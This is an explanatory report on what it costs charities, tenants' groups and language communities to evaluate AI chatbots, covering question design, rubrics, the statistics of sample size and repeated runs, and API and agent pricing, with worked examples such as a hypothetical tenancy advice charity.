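# What it costs small communities to evaluate the AI they use

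## What a community evaluation involves and what has to be paid for

Charities, tenants' groups, clinics and speakers of smaller languages increasingly use chatbots and other products built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write replies. The companies that make these models test them extensively, mainly on general abilities such as reasoning and coding. Far fewer people test them on the questions a housing adviser or a village health worker hears in an ordinary week. To find out how a model handles those questions, a small community has to run a test or persuade someone else to run one, and the test costs money whoever runs it. A small community here means a nonprofit, local association, language group or similar body with little money and few or no technical staff.

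A community needs a behavioral evaluation, in which people give an AI system realistic inputs and grade what it says or does against stated criteria. The Tenants' Union of New South Wales published a very small one in March 2026, described in *AI & tenancy advice* (Ross, 2026). The union asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot when a renter must leave if a landlord who wants to move back in has given 41 days' notice by text message. It looked for five elements in each answer, including the correct notice period, which is 60 or 90 days depending on the lease. Gemini gave both periods, while ChatGPT and Copilot left the impression that 90 days always applied. But Gemini also invented a requirement for a statutory declaration, which could lead a renter to fight a valid notice.

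### Benchmarks, user feedback and what they leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and grading rules for comparing models, and most benchmarks are meant to measure a general ability. The review *Measuring what Matters* (2025) classed the thing measured as a general capability 321 times and as a specific application 118 times. A high general score is fair evidence that a model is capable, but weaker evidence that it will answer a particular group's questions well. In Britain, government testing put the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat, the government's chatbot, at around 90%. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group then tried its own tax questions and found the chatbot less reliable than that, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). When asked whether giving a house to a sister would trigger capital gains tax, the chatbot said it would not and did not mention that tax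 law generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value. The group's test was smaller than the government's, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Communities often want to know things that no general benchmark covers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* gives three cases. Civic activists in Taiwan want to know whether a model can summarise policy proposals without a partisan or geopolitical tilt. City builders in Bhutan need to test whether AI can help plan infrastructure that respects local culture. Domestic violence support networks in Mexico need to test whether a system can sustain trauma-informed counselling in Spanish. None of these cases comes with an answer key, and the tests would differ a good deal. In the Taiwanese case, readers from different parties could mark individual summaries. Counselling has to stay good over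 many turns of conversation, and each turn adds another answer to pay for and read.

Feedback buttons do not fill the gap, because a thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer but not what the user was trying to do. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 college students to report on their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet they reported that 23.1% of their tasks failed, and that figure includes only the failures they noticed. One tenant came to a housing clinic at the University of Sussex with nine legal grounds that were clearly and confidently presented and plainly influenced by AI. Only one was feasible, but she might well have given the AI's answer a thumbs-up.

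A behavioral evaluation tests whether a system performs as intended, which is a narrower aim than proving that it does good. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), written for nonprofits and their funders, separates this question from whether people keep using the system, whether it changes their behavior, and whether their lives improve. A community with little money can most easily start with the first question.

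### The work in order

Community members are best placed to choose the questions, because they know what gets asked. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the fullest worked example, a health evaluation in India called Samiksha. Researchers interviewed five health organisations, sorted the topics these organisations raised into eight broad themes, and paid fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write questions from their own lives. They ended up with 810 questions, including whether papaya leaves help against dengue and whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children. A bigger institution can draw on its own departments. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the City of Amsterdam took its criteria from a board of nine staff, research with practitioners and a survey of chatbot users.

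A mistake in choosing what to measure is hard to repair later. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), by the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American housing nonprofit, describes testing several models for racial steering, the practice of directing home buyers to different areas by race. The nonprofit concluded that the highest-stakes decisions are what to measure and why. A test of whether models get house prices right will not detect steering, however well somebody runs it.

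People who know the subject then write the rubric, the list of criteria a grader uses to mark each answer. Its form depends on whether the questions have right answers. Many of Samiksha's questions have no single right answer, and writing reference answers would have taken a lot of expert time, so Hamna and colleagues had graders judge each reply on clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness.

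Tenancy law does have right answers, but a rubric that checks only for those can miss serious failures. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, had two legal experts grade answers to 300 questions about renting in New South Wales. The most basic system they tried reached the correct outcome 82.3% of the time, but 20.7% of its answers contained at least one serious failure, such as law from the wrong jurisdiction, an unsupported deadline, or a confident reply where the system should have asked for a missing fact. These shares total more than 100%, so some answers reached the correct outcome but were still seriously flawed. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small, and a stronger one would presumably do better on both measures. The rubric is more durable than these results, and a tenants' charity elsewhere could reuse its seven categories of serious failure almost unchanged.

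Collecting the answers is the most technical step. Someone who can write a short program, perhaps a volunteer, uses it to send every question to every model and save the replies. The program reaches each model through an API, a paid interface that connects software to a company's model. Testers can instead type the questions into the public apps, as the Tenants' Union did. This is slower, but the answers are closer to what a renter sees.

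The model's answers are then graded by people or by another language model, called an AI judge. Samiksha used 23 native speakers for the main grading and had two AI judges grade the same answers. The AI judges' scores correlated only weakly with the human scores, at about 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Someone comfortable with simple statistics counts the results, works out how uncertain they are, and reads each failed answer. Staff write up the findings in words that members can use. They also publish enough of the questions, rubric and settings for others to check the work, but may hold back some questions because a model trained on them will score misleadingly high.

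A result applies only to the model version tested, so the community has to repeat the evaluation when the model changes. It can reuse the questions and the rubric, but it cannot count on having the same AI judge. The National Fair Housing Alliance warns that a company may withdraw the judge model, which would break the whole evaluation setup.

The Center for Global Development expects engineers to lead most of this work, with support from subject experts. It says that consultants may fill these roles and that one person may hold several. In a small community, that person is often an adviser with a full caseload.

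### What makes a result credible

Official guidance gives small communities limited help with this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency, recommends automated tests as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, doesn't cover how to build an evaluation of one's own. It also leaves out propensity evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. Most of what a community wants falls under these two topics. The network treats the question of which practices an evaluator with little money should put first as open.

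A workable standard for a small community has five requirements: the questions reflect real use, there are enough of them, the community accepts the grading, the testers document their settings, and the testers are independent of the model's maker.

Real questions contain mistakes and omissions, and a credible test keeps them. For *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, the British consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT and Copilot in September 2025 how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, when the limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. Neither corrected the figure. The Open Data Institute found that the model Qwen3-32B gave a small charity a tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines the deadline.

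Asking a single question once can expose an error, but it isn't enough to rank three models, because the same model may answer differently the next time. The Center for Global Development sets a minimum of 30 to 50 test items for an organisation checking its own product. Telling two similar models apart takes more test items, and the number needed is a statistical question.

Whether members accept the grading depends on who wrote the criteria as well as who applied them. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers working with three communities found that many rubrics written by language models missed features that mattered to the members. As a cheap safeguard, they suggest showing members the machine-written rubric and asking whether it makes sense to them. A grading that members accept can still be wrong. Samiksha's graders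 used general knowledge to mark whether medical information seemed trustworthy, and a community that has to know whether the advice is safe also needs a clinician.

Small changes in settings can change the results. The Collective Intelligence Project points to the wording of the prompt and to temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Answers still vary somewhat at a temperature of zero, so testers should put each question to the same model more than once and record the model version, the provider and every setting. Which? even reset its test computer to an identical state between runs.

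A small Spanish-language team argues in *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs* that evaluations should be independent because a company that both builds a model and designs the test can unintentionally tune one to the other. In practice, independence is a matter of degree. One of Samiksha's three partners was Microsoft Research India, part of a company that sells AI products, though none of the three models tested was Microsoft's.

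### The cost equation

The whole bill has five parts:

total = setup + answers + grading + human review + staff and hosting

In symbols, C = S + aN + gN + hn + F, where N is the number of answers:

N = questions × models × repeats

Here *a* is the price of one answer, *g* the price of having an AI judge grade it, *h* the cost of one human reading, and *n* the number of human readings.

| Term | What the money buys | What makes it grow |
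|---|---|---|
| Setup (S) | Consultation, question writing, the rubric, a trial run | More questions, more languages |
| Answers (aN) | Use of the models under test | More questions, models or repeats |
| Grading (gN) | Use of an AI judge | The same, and a second judge |
| Human review (hn) | Reviewers' time | A larger share of answers read, more readers per answer |
| Staff and hosting (F) | Coordination, analysis, publication, storage | A longer project, more frequent retests |

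"Repeats" is the number of times each question is put to a model, so a question asked once has a value of 1. Which? put 40 questions to six tools, but Google's AI Overview answered only 28 of them, so the experts read 228 answers instead of 240. Samiksha put 810 questions to three models, which produced 2,430 answers. Its reviewers were also asked to compare the models' answers in pairs, with three pairs per question, which adds 2,430 comparisons. Human readings can therefore outnumber answers, and in a test with no AI judge there are usually at least as many readings as answers.

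People's time is the easiest cost to leave out. The Spanish-language team reported spending about $2,040, excluding salaries, on 105 mathematics problems and the computing to run them. It estimated that a similar team would need about three full-time people for three to four months. In Samiksha, the five health organisations gave interviews without payment, so they bore the cost of that time, and it does not appear in any accounts.

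Answers, grading and human review are variable costs that rise with the size of the test. Setup and much of the staff time are fixed costs. A community pays them before it has any results, and they stay the same however many people benefit.

A hypothetical tenants' advice charity wants to know which of five models gives renters the safest answers. Its advisers draw 200 questions from past casework, remove the personal details and write grading criteria for each. A volunteer puts every question to every model three times, so the charity has 200 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 answers to pay for and grade. A sixth model would add 600 answers but no new questions to write. Twenty more questions would add only 300 answers, but an adviser would have to write criteria for each question. Both the fixed costs and the variable costs of 3,000 answers are the same whether the charity advises 300 renters a year or 30,000,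 so the cost per renter is a hundred times as high with 300.

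## How many questions and repeated runs a credible result needs

The hypothetical tenants' charity had no particular reason to choose 200 questions and three repeats, yet those two numbers determine most of its bill. Going from 200 questions to 400 roughly doubles the variable costs, and the advisers also have to write criteria for the additional 200. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

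### The margin of error on a pass rate

Suppose a model would pass a share *p* of all the questions that renters might ask it. The charity can't ask them all, so it draws *n* of them at random and counts the passes. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats every evaluation as a sample from a much larger set of questions.

Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, so that the average score is *p*. A pass lies 1 − *p* above that average and happens with probability *p*; a fail lies *p* below it and happens with probability 1 − *p*. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², or simply p(1 − p). The variances of independent scores add up, so the total of *n* scores has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by *n* to get a pass rate divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error:

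SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In about 95% of samples, the measured pass rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. For a model that passes 80% of the time, 100 questions give a standard error of √(0.16/100) = 0.04, or a margin of about ±8 points. With 400 questions the margin is about ±4, and with the charity's 200 it is ±5.5. The Center for Global Development's minimum of 30 to 50 test items gives a margin of ±14 to ±11 points, which is enough for little more than telling a usable product from a poor one.

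The formula is an approximation that works badly on small tests. If a model passes all 30 questions, the formula gives a margin of zero, as though the test had proved the model perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried the formula on tens of thousands of simulated tests. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing it with the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, either of which takes a few lines of code. For 30 passes out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from about 89% to 100%.

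Both formulas assume that questions are independent, but a community's questions often aren't. An adviser may write five questions from one case file, and a model that misreads the lease in that file will probably fail all five. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect using school mathematics templates, each with many versions that differ only in their details. When each of 100 problems came from its own template, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next. When the 100 problems were ten versions of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points.

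Survey statisticians calculate that grouping questions by source multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions from each source and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the results within a source are. Qiu found a ρ of about 0.74 for the mathematics templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. If the charity takes five questions from each of 40 cases, its 200 questions give about as much precision as 50 independent ones if ρ is 0.74, or 170 if ρ is 0.04. Tenancy cases presumably fall in between. Drawing each question from a different case avoids the problem and costs little more.

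Translating questions has the same effect, because versions of the same question are not independent. In an example from Miller, a benchmark had 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, or 2,500 questions. The simple formula gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but the correct figure was 1.62. A language network that translates 50 questions into four languages has 50 questions for each language's score, but far fewer than 200 independent questions for the overall score.

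### Telling two models apart

A comparison needs more questions than a single score, because both scores are uncertain. Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. By convention, testers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and aim for 80% power, which requires the true difference to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors wide. With a separate random set of questions for each model, the number needed per model is

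n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a model that scores 80% from one that scores 85% takes roughly 900 questions per model, using the formula 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.05², where 7.84 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. If each model gets a separate set, someone has to write 1,800 questions.

Asking both models the same questions greatly reduces the number needed. A hard question tends to be hard for both, so its difficulty largely cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. The difference then depends on the questions that one model passes and the other fails. If these make up a share *d* of the total, the variance of the difference is d − (p₁ − p₂)². If the models' failures were unrelated, they would disagree on 29% of the questions, and the charity would still need about 900. If they disagree on 15%, it needs about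 460, which is also the number it has to write, because both models answer the same set. Miller calls the gain "free", and it nearly is, provided the tester keeps the result for every question instead of only the totals.

Few small communities can write even 460 good questions. With 200 questions and 15% disagreement, the charity can reliably detect a gap of about 7.5 points. It is also comparing five models, which makes ten pairs, so the risk of at least one false alarm is well above 5%. The evalstats package, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), takes a spreadsheet of results, widens the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons, and marks which models are tied.

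*Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs* advises small teams to treat models with similar scores as equivalent for now and to choose between them on cost and fit. That is sensible when the models differ a little in average quality, but less sensible when one of them occasionally makes a serious error, such as telling a renter to ignore an eviction notice.

### Rare, serious failures

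Suppose the charity finds no serious failures at all. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Even after 300 trials with no failures, the true failure rate could be about 1%, and a chatbot with that rate would give about 100 seriously wrong answers in a year of 10,000 questions. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials with no failures.

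Common failures take far fewer questions to find. The basic tenancy system that Liang and colleagues tested failed seriously on 20.7% of its answers, and at that rate 13 random questions have a 95% chance of exposing at least one serious failure. A small test can therefore be enough to show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

The rule holds only if the 300 trials are 300 different questions. Asking 100 questions three times each isn't enough, because a model that handles a question well once will probably do so again. The questions also have to resemble what renters ask, and the grader has to notice every failure.

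A test that has been cut to fit a budget is most likely to miss rare failures. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a public collection of more than 70 evaluations, whose volunteers check each one by running it. When the full set costs too much, they often run a random part of it, limited to $100 or to 10–20% of the data, and the maintainers acknowledge that this may miss rare but important cases. A charity that can't write 3,000 questions can instead write 100 about the situations where a wrong answer does the most harm, such as eviction deadlines. It can then report a failure rate for eviction deadlines, though not for all questions.

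### New questions or more repeats

Some of the uncertainty in a score comes from the luck of a single run. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (B + W/K) / n

Here *B* is the between-question variance, or how much the model's chance of passing varies from question to question. *W* is the within-question variance, the average variation when the model answers the same question again, and *K* is the number of repeats. Adding questions reduces the contribution of both *B* and *W*, while adding repeats reduces only the contribution of *W*.

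Repeats therefore help more when *W* is larger. In Miller's illustration, a model's chance of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes *W* twice as large as *B*, and a second run cuts the variance by a third. Real models have mostly been more consistent than that. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result all five times on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, *W* was about a third of *B*, so even unlimited repeats would narrow the margin of error by just 14%; for the most variable model, they would narrow it by 23%. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, similarly found that all five runs gave the same result in 82.5% of 280 combinations of model and task.

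The table applies both ratios to a model that passes 80% of the charity's questions.

| Design | Answers per model | Margin if W is a third of B | Margin if W is twice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, asked once | 200 | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| 200 questions, asked three times | 600 | ±5.1 points | ±4.1 points |
| 600 questions, asked once | 600 | ±3.2 points | ±3.2 points |

For the same number of answers, new questions give a smaller margin of error than repeated runs in both cases. Testers often miss this because they treat repeated answers to the same question as independent results. With 600 answers to 200 questions, they will report a margin of ±3.2 points when the true margin is ±4 or ±5. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling five runs per problem in this way made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been.

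But a new question takes an adviser's time, while a repeat takes only another answer and another grade. Zhou and colleagues work out the best number of repeats for a fixed budget:

K = √((W/B) × (cost of a question / cost of an answer))

The cost of an answer has to include grading it. If *W* is a third of *B*, three repeats are the best choice when a question costs about 27 times as much as a graded answer, or about 135 times as much when five models share each question. The difference may well be that large if an AI judge does the grading, but not if people do. An adviser who takes 20 minutes to write a question and four to read an answer spends only five times as long on the question, and should ask each question once and use the remaining time to write more.

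Some tests are much noisier than these. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), on building tests for particular applications, cites a small benchmark in which the measured gap between two configurations varied by a median of 14.4 points across identical re-runs. It also reports an AI judge that changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at a temperature of zero. An inconsistent judge adds to *W* just as an inconsistent model does, so a community can't use the ratio from a programming benchmark, where a computer checks every answer exactly.

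The charity can measure the ratio in a pilot. Asking 50 questions three times each would give a rough estimate. Zhou and colleagues got a usable estimate from two or three runs on half their problems. Abbas and colleagues ask 100 questions ten times each, but that makes 1,000 answers per model, more than the 600 the charity plans for its whole evaluation.

### The AI4Math experiment on repeats

AI4Math is a benchmark of 105 mathematics problems written by a Spanish-language team. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, the same team (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested how many runs a small group needs. They gave eight models the problems in Spanish and in English, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They ran every combination three times at a temperature of 0.7, which lets answers vary a good deal, and checked all 10,080 answers by hand against the known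 solutions.

Three runs in each of four conditions gave 12 single-run rankings. In ten of them, at least one pair of models was in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs. Averaging two runs removed about 83% of these reversals. But the standard error fell only about 5%, from 2.88 points with one run to 2.73 with three, and the extra runs didn't change which differences the team found statistically significant. The team chose two runs as its default, with an optional third.

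These results are compatible because a swap in any one of the 28 pairs formed by the eight models was enough to mark a ranking as unstable, even if the two models were nearly level. The top two, Grok-4 at 79.7% and o3-mini at 77.5%, were statistically indistinguishable. The 83% is also somewhat inflated, because both runs in each two-run average are also part of the three-run ranking used as the reference. Every run used the same 105 problems, so the experiment can't show whether a different set would have produced the same order.

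Repeated runs help more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Asking both models the same questions cancels much of the variance between questions, so random variation between runs makes up a larger share of what is left. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and answers that vary a lot from run to run, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. A community therefore has good reason to pay for a second run if it wants to publish a ranking, but it should usually write more questions first if it wants to publish a failure rate.

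Testers can also vary a question instead of repeating it word for word. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a multilingual mathematics benchmark, used five versions of each problem, which largely stabilised its rankings; using ten changed little. A tenants' charity could change the dates, the rent or the type of lease. Varying a question is a good way to check whether a correct answer was luck, but Qiu's figures show that versions of one question are a poor substitute for new ones.

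### Methods that shrink a benchmark

Researchers have found ways to get nearly the same results from fewer questions on established benchmarks. In 2023, Perlitz and colleagues examined HELM, Stanford's large collection of language model tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that they cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, runs a small test on every model and then tests only the leading ones thoroughly.

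*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cut MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated the full score to within about 2% on average. It used item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. These patterns show which questions can stand in for many others. Choosing these questions required results from models that had already taken the whole exam.

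This dependence on past results is a weakness. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 shrinking methods on 19 benchmarks. Picking questions at random and fitting a simple regression beat most of the more elaborate methods. All the methods did markedly worse when the new model was stronger than those already tested, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction "fails just when it is most needed".

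Newer methods still need data, but less of it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's score on one known benchmark from scores on others. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) handles cases where few models have been run on a benchmark and they answered different questions. It can also predict the score of a model that has never been run on the benchmark, but only if other models have.

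The tenants' charity has 200 new questions and no past results. To learn which 100 it could drop, it would first have to run all 200 on many models, which would cost more than it could save. Shrinking the test also doesn't reduce the cost of writing the questions, because all 200 must be written before any can be dropped. Even if the shorter test ranked the five models in the same order, all five could still give dangerous advice too often, which is what the charity most needs to know. An average error of two points is larger than the 1% failure rate that took 300 clean trials to rule out.

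Savings are smaller for agents, AI systems that take many steps and use tools to finish a task, such as filling in a benefits claim. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight agent benchmarks and kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed. This removed 44–70% of the tasks, which cuts the cost of a test by a factor of two or three. The rankings remained reliable, but predictions of the actual scores became much less accurate when an agent ran on unfamiliar software. The rule also removes every task that most agents pass, and those tasks are the most likely to reveal a rare, serious failure. Repeated runs also matter more for agents, because someone who relies on an agent needs it to work every time. On one test of customer service tasks, success fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs.

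A small community can still use Flash-HELM's idea of testing in stages, because it needs no past results. The charity could put its 200 questions to all five models once, for 1,000 answers, and then run two more repeats on the best two, for another 800. That makes 1,800 answers instead of 3,000, with the repeats used where the choice is close. The charity could also stop as soon as one model is clearly ahead, but checking the score after every batch with the ordinary formulas raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real lead. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) is part of the research on methods that allow such checks at any time, some of which also need fewer questions. These methods take more statistical skill than the Wilson interval, so the charity would probably have to find a volunteer who has it.

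## The cost of getting answers from the models

The tenants' charity has to buy 3,000 answers for its full design, or 1,800 if it tests in stages. At December 2026 list prices, 3,000 chatbot answers cost between about $1 and $250, depending mainly on which model writes them and how much it reasons before answering. They are one of the smallest items in the charity's budget. Agents are the exception, because an agent may take dozens of steps on a single task and the tester pays for each one.

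### How companies charge for an answer

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. In English, 100 tokens are roughly 75 words. Input tokens, which are everything the tester sends, have one price. Output tokens, which the model writes, have a higher one. The bill is

cost = answers × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

where the token counts are averages per answer. The part in brackets is *a*, the price of one answer in the cost equation.

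Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they reply. Companies hide most of this text from the user but bill it as output, so a 500-token reply that follows 1,500 tokens of reasoning costs as much as a 2,000-token reply with no reasoning. A community can't estimate the amount of hidden text by reading the answers, but the API reports token counts with each reply, so a pilot of 50 questions gives a good estimate.

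Anthropic's *Pricing* lists its most capable generally available model, Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Each company also offers a mid-priced model at $2 for input and $10 for output. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are much cheaper because many hosting companies compete to offer them. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, recorded prices in September and October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The median price per million output tokens was $0.42 for DeepSeek V3.2 and $0.17 for GPT-OSS-120B.

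The table shows the cost of getting all 3,000 answers from each model, at 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens per answer. For the two open-weight models, it applies the output price to input tokens as well, which slightly overstates their cost.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Without reasoning | With 1,500 reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $72 | $252 |
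| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $18 | $63 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.90 | $3.15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.42 / $0.42 | $1.26 | $3.15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.17 / $0.17 | $0.51 | $1.28 |

The charity is comparing five models, so each one answers 600 times. If it picks both models in the first row, both in the second and DeepSeek V3.2, and all of them reason, it will pay about $127.

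Two models with the same list price can cost different amounts to use, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic says its newer models turn the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones. Smaller languages often need more tokens per sentence than English, because the software that divides text is fitted mainly to widely written languages. A language group whose text takes three times as many tokens would pay up to three times as much, or about $750 for 3,000 answers from a top model.

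### Discounts and extra charges

Evaluators can usually wait a few hours for answers, and companies charge less for requests that don't need an immediate response. Anthropic takes 50% off both input and output for requests submitted as a batch. OpenAI also has a half-price tier, and for several models it takes 30% off background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window. Half-price rates on the four commercial models would cut the charity's bill from $127 to about $64.

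Caching saves money when many requests begin with the same text, because the company can reuse its processing of that text. It would save the charity little, because the charity's questions are short and all different, and input accounts for only $12 of the $252 in the table's first row. It saves more for a group that has built its own chatbot and puts a long document before every question. A 10,000-token guide to tenancy law would add $48 to the cost of 600 answers from Claude Fable 5.2. With caching, the first request stores the guide for 10 cents and the others read it at $0.20 per million tokens, so the guide adds about $1.30. The requests have to follow each other closely, since the cheaper kind of cache lasts only five minutes after its last use. Caching never reuses an answer, so three repeats still produce three separate answers.

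Web search can cost more than the answers. Both companies charge $10 per 1,000 searches and bill the text of the search results as input. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens. If a top model ran one search and read five full pages for each of 3,000 answers, the searches would cost $30 and the pages $300, raising the total from $252 to $582. Testers could avoid these charges by switching search off, but a renter whose app searches the web will get different answers from the ones they tested.

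Some groups can't let casework leave a particular country. Both companies charge 10% more to keep the processing in one region, where they offer that option. Mistakes are more likely to add to the bill, because a tester who finds an error in the instructions after collecting all the answers has to buy them again. Doubling the estimate would cover that, and for the charity this comes to only about $250 without any discount.

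### What two research teams paid

Published bills confirm that single answers are cheap. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether emotional stories sway models that are supposed to apply fixed rules. In one case, a loan applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rule requires 680. The models' decisions were almost the same whether the test added a vivid story of hardship or a dull passage of the same length. The study collected 16,564 valid answers from eight models for $5.35, or about 0.03 cents each, in a little over nine hours on an ordinary computer.

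Several features of the test kept that figure low. All eight models were small or cheap. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for $2.72, half the bill, while 1,955 answers from Mistral-7B cost 3 cents. The models' replies followed a fixed format and averaged about 160 tokens. A rule determined each correct decision, so nobody had to pay for grading. The same token counts would cost about $160 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, not including any reasoning tokens.

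The $5.35 also covers only the main experiment. Repeating all ten experiments would cost about $65, for 67,528 valid answers, and neither amount includes the researchers' time. All of the main experiment's answers came from nine basic cases, reworded and repeated, so their number overstates the variety of what was tested. A tenants' charity needs more distinct cases, and writing them costs far more than running them.

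Giordano and Razniewski ran a test closer in scale to a full comparison of products. They asked 20 models to list everything they knew about 500 subjects, with requests like "Tell me everything you know about Martin Luther King". They ran this main experiment five times, for a total of 50,000 answers, and also ran four further experiments. They spent about $650 on OpenRouter, including retries and trial runs, and $55 on web searches to build the reference material. The main experiment therefore cost at most 1.3 cents an answer.

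The researchers' $705 figure doesn't include hardware. They ran the AI judge and the model that prepared the reference material on their own machines, and put no price on either. They released 387,732 judged statements with the benchmark. A community without a university's computers would have to pay for that work by the token.

The study also shows that turning down a model's reasoning is a risky way to save money. At its lowest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects, compared with 15 at its highest. Its combined score for accuracy and completeness, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.286 at the lowest setting to 0.438 at the highest. The setting made little difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A community can't tell in advance whether the setting will affect its model's results, so it should test the model at the setting its members get.

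Very large tests of single answers can still be expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that Stanford's HELM cost roughly $100,000 in total in 2022, for 30 models and 42 scenarios. API charges ranged from $85 for the cheapest model to $10,926 for the most expensive. HELM was built to cover as many uses of language models as possible, and a housing charity has no reason to test that broadly.

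### Why agents cost so much more

An agent works in steps, and at each step the model normally reads the whole record of the task so far. If every step adds *t* tokens to the record, the model reads *t* tokens at the first step, 2*t* at the second, and so on. Over *K* steps the input comes to

t + 2t + … + Kt = tK(K + 1)/2

so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input. With 1,000 new tokens per step, a 30-step task takes 465,000 input tokens, which cost $3.72 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Caching helps a great deal here, because almost all of the record is text that the model has already read. It brings the $3.72 down to about 39 cents. Long conversations follow the same formula, so a 20-turn counselling session costs much more than 20 separate questions.

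The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, is the best-documented example of these costs. Its organisers tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, they spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or $1.84 per attempt at a task. By April 2026 the leaderboard had grown to 26,597 attempts. At $1.84 each, 3,000 attempts would cost the tenants' charity about $5,500.

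Costs vary widely around that average. Running one agent on all of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829 before any savings from caching. Testing one agent on a set of airline customer service tasks cost between $0.31 and $180. Much of the difference comes from the software around the model, which controls the information it receives and the tools it can use. In a separate $22,000 study, the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 depending on the agent's configuration.

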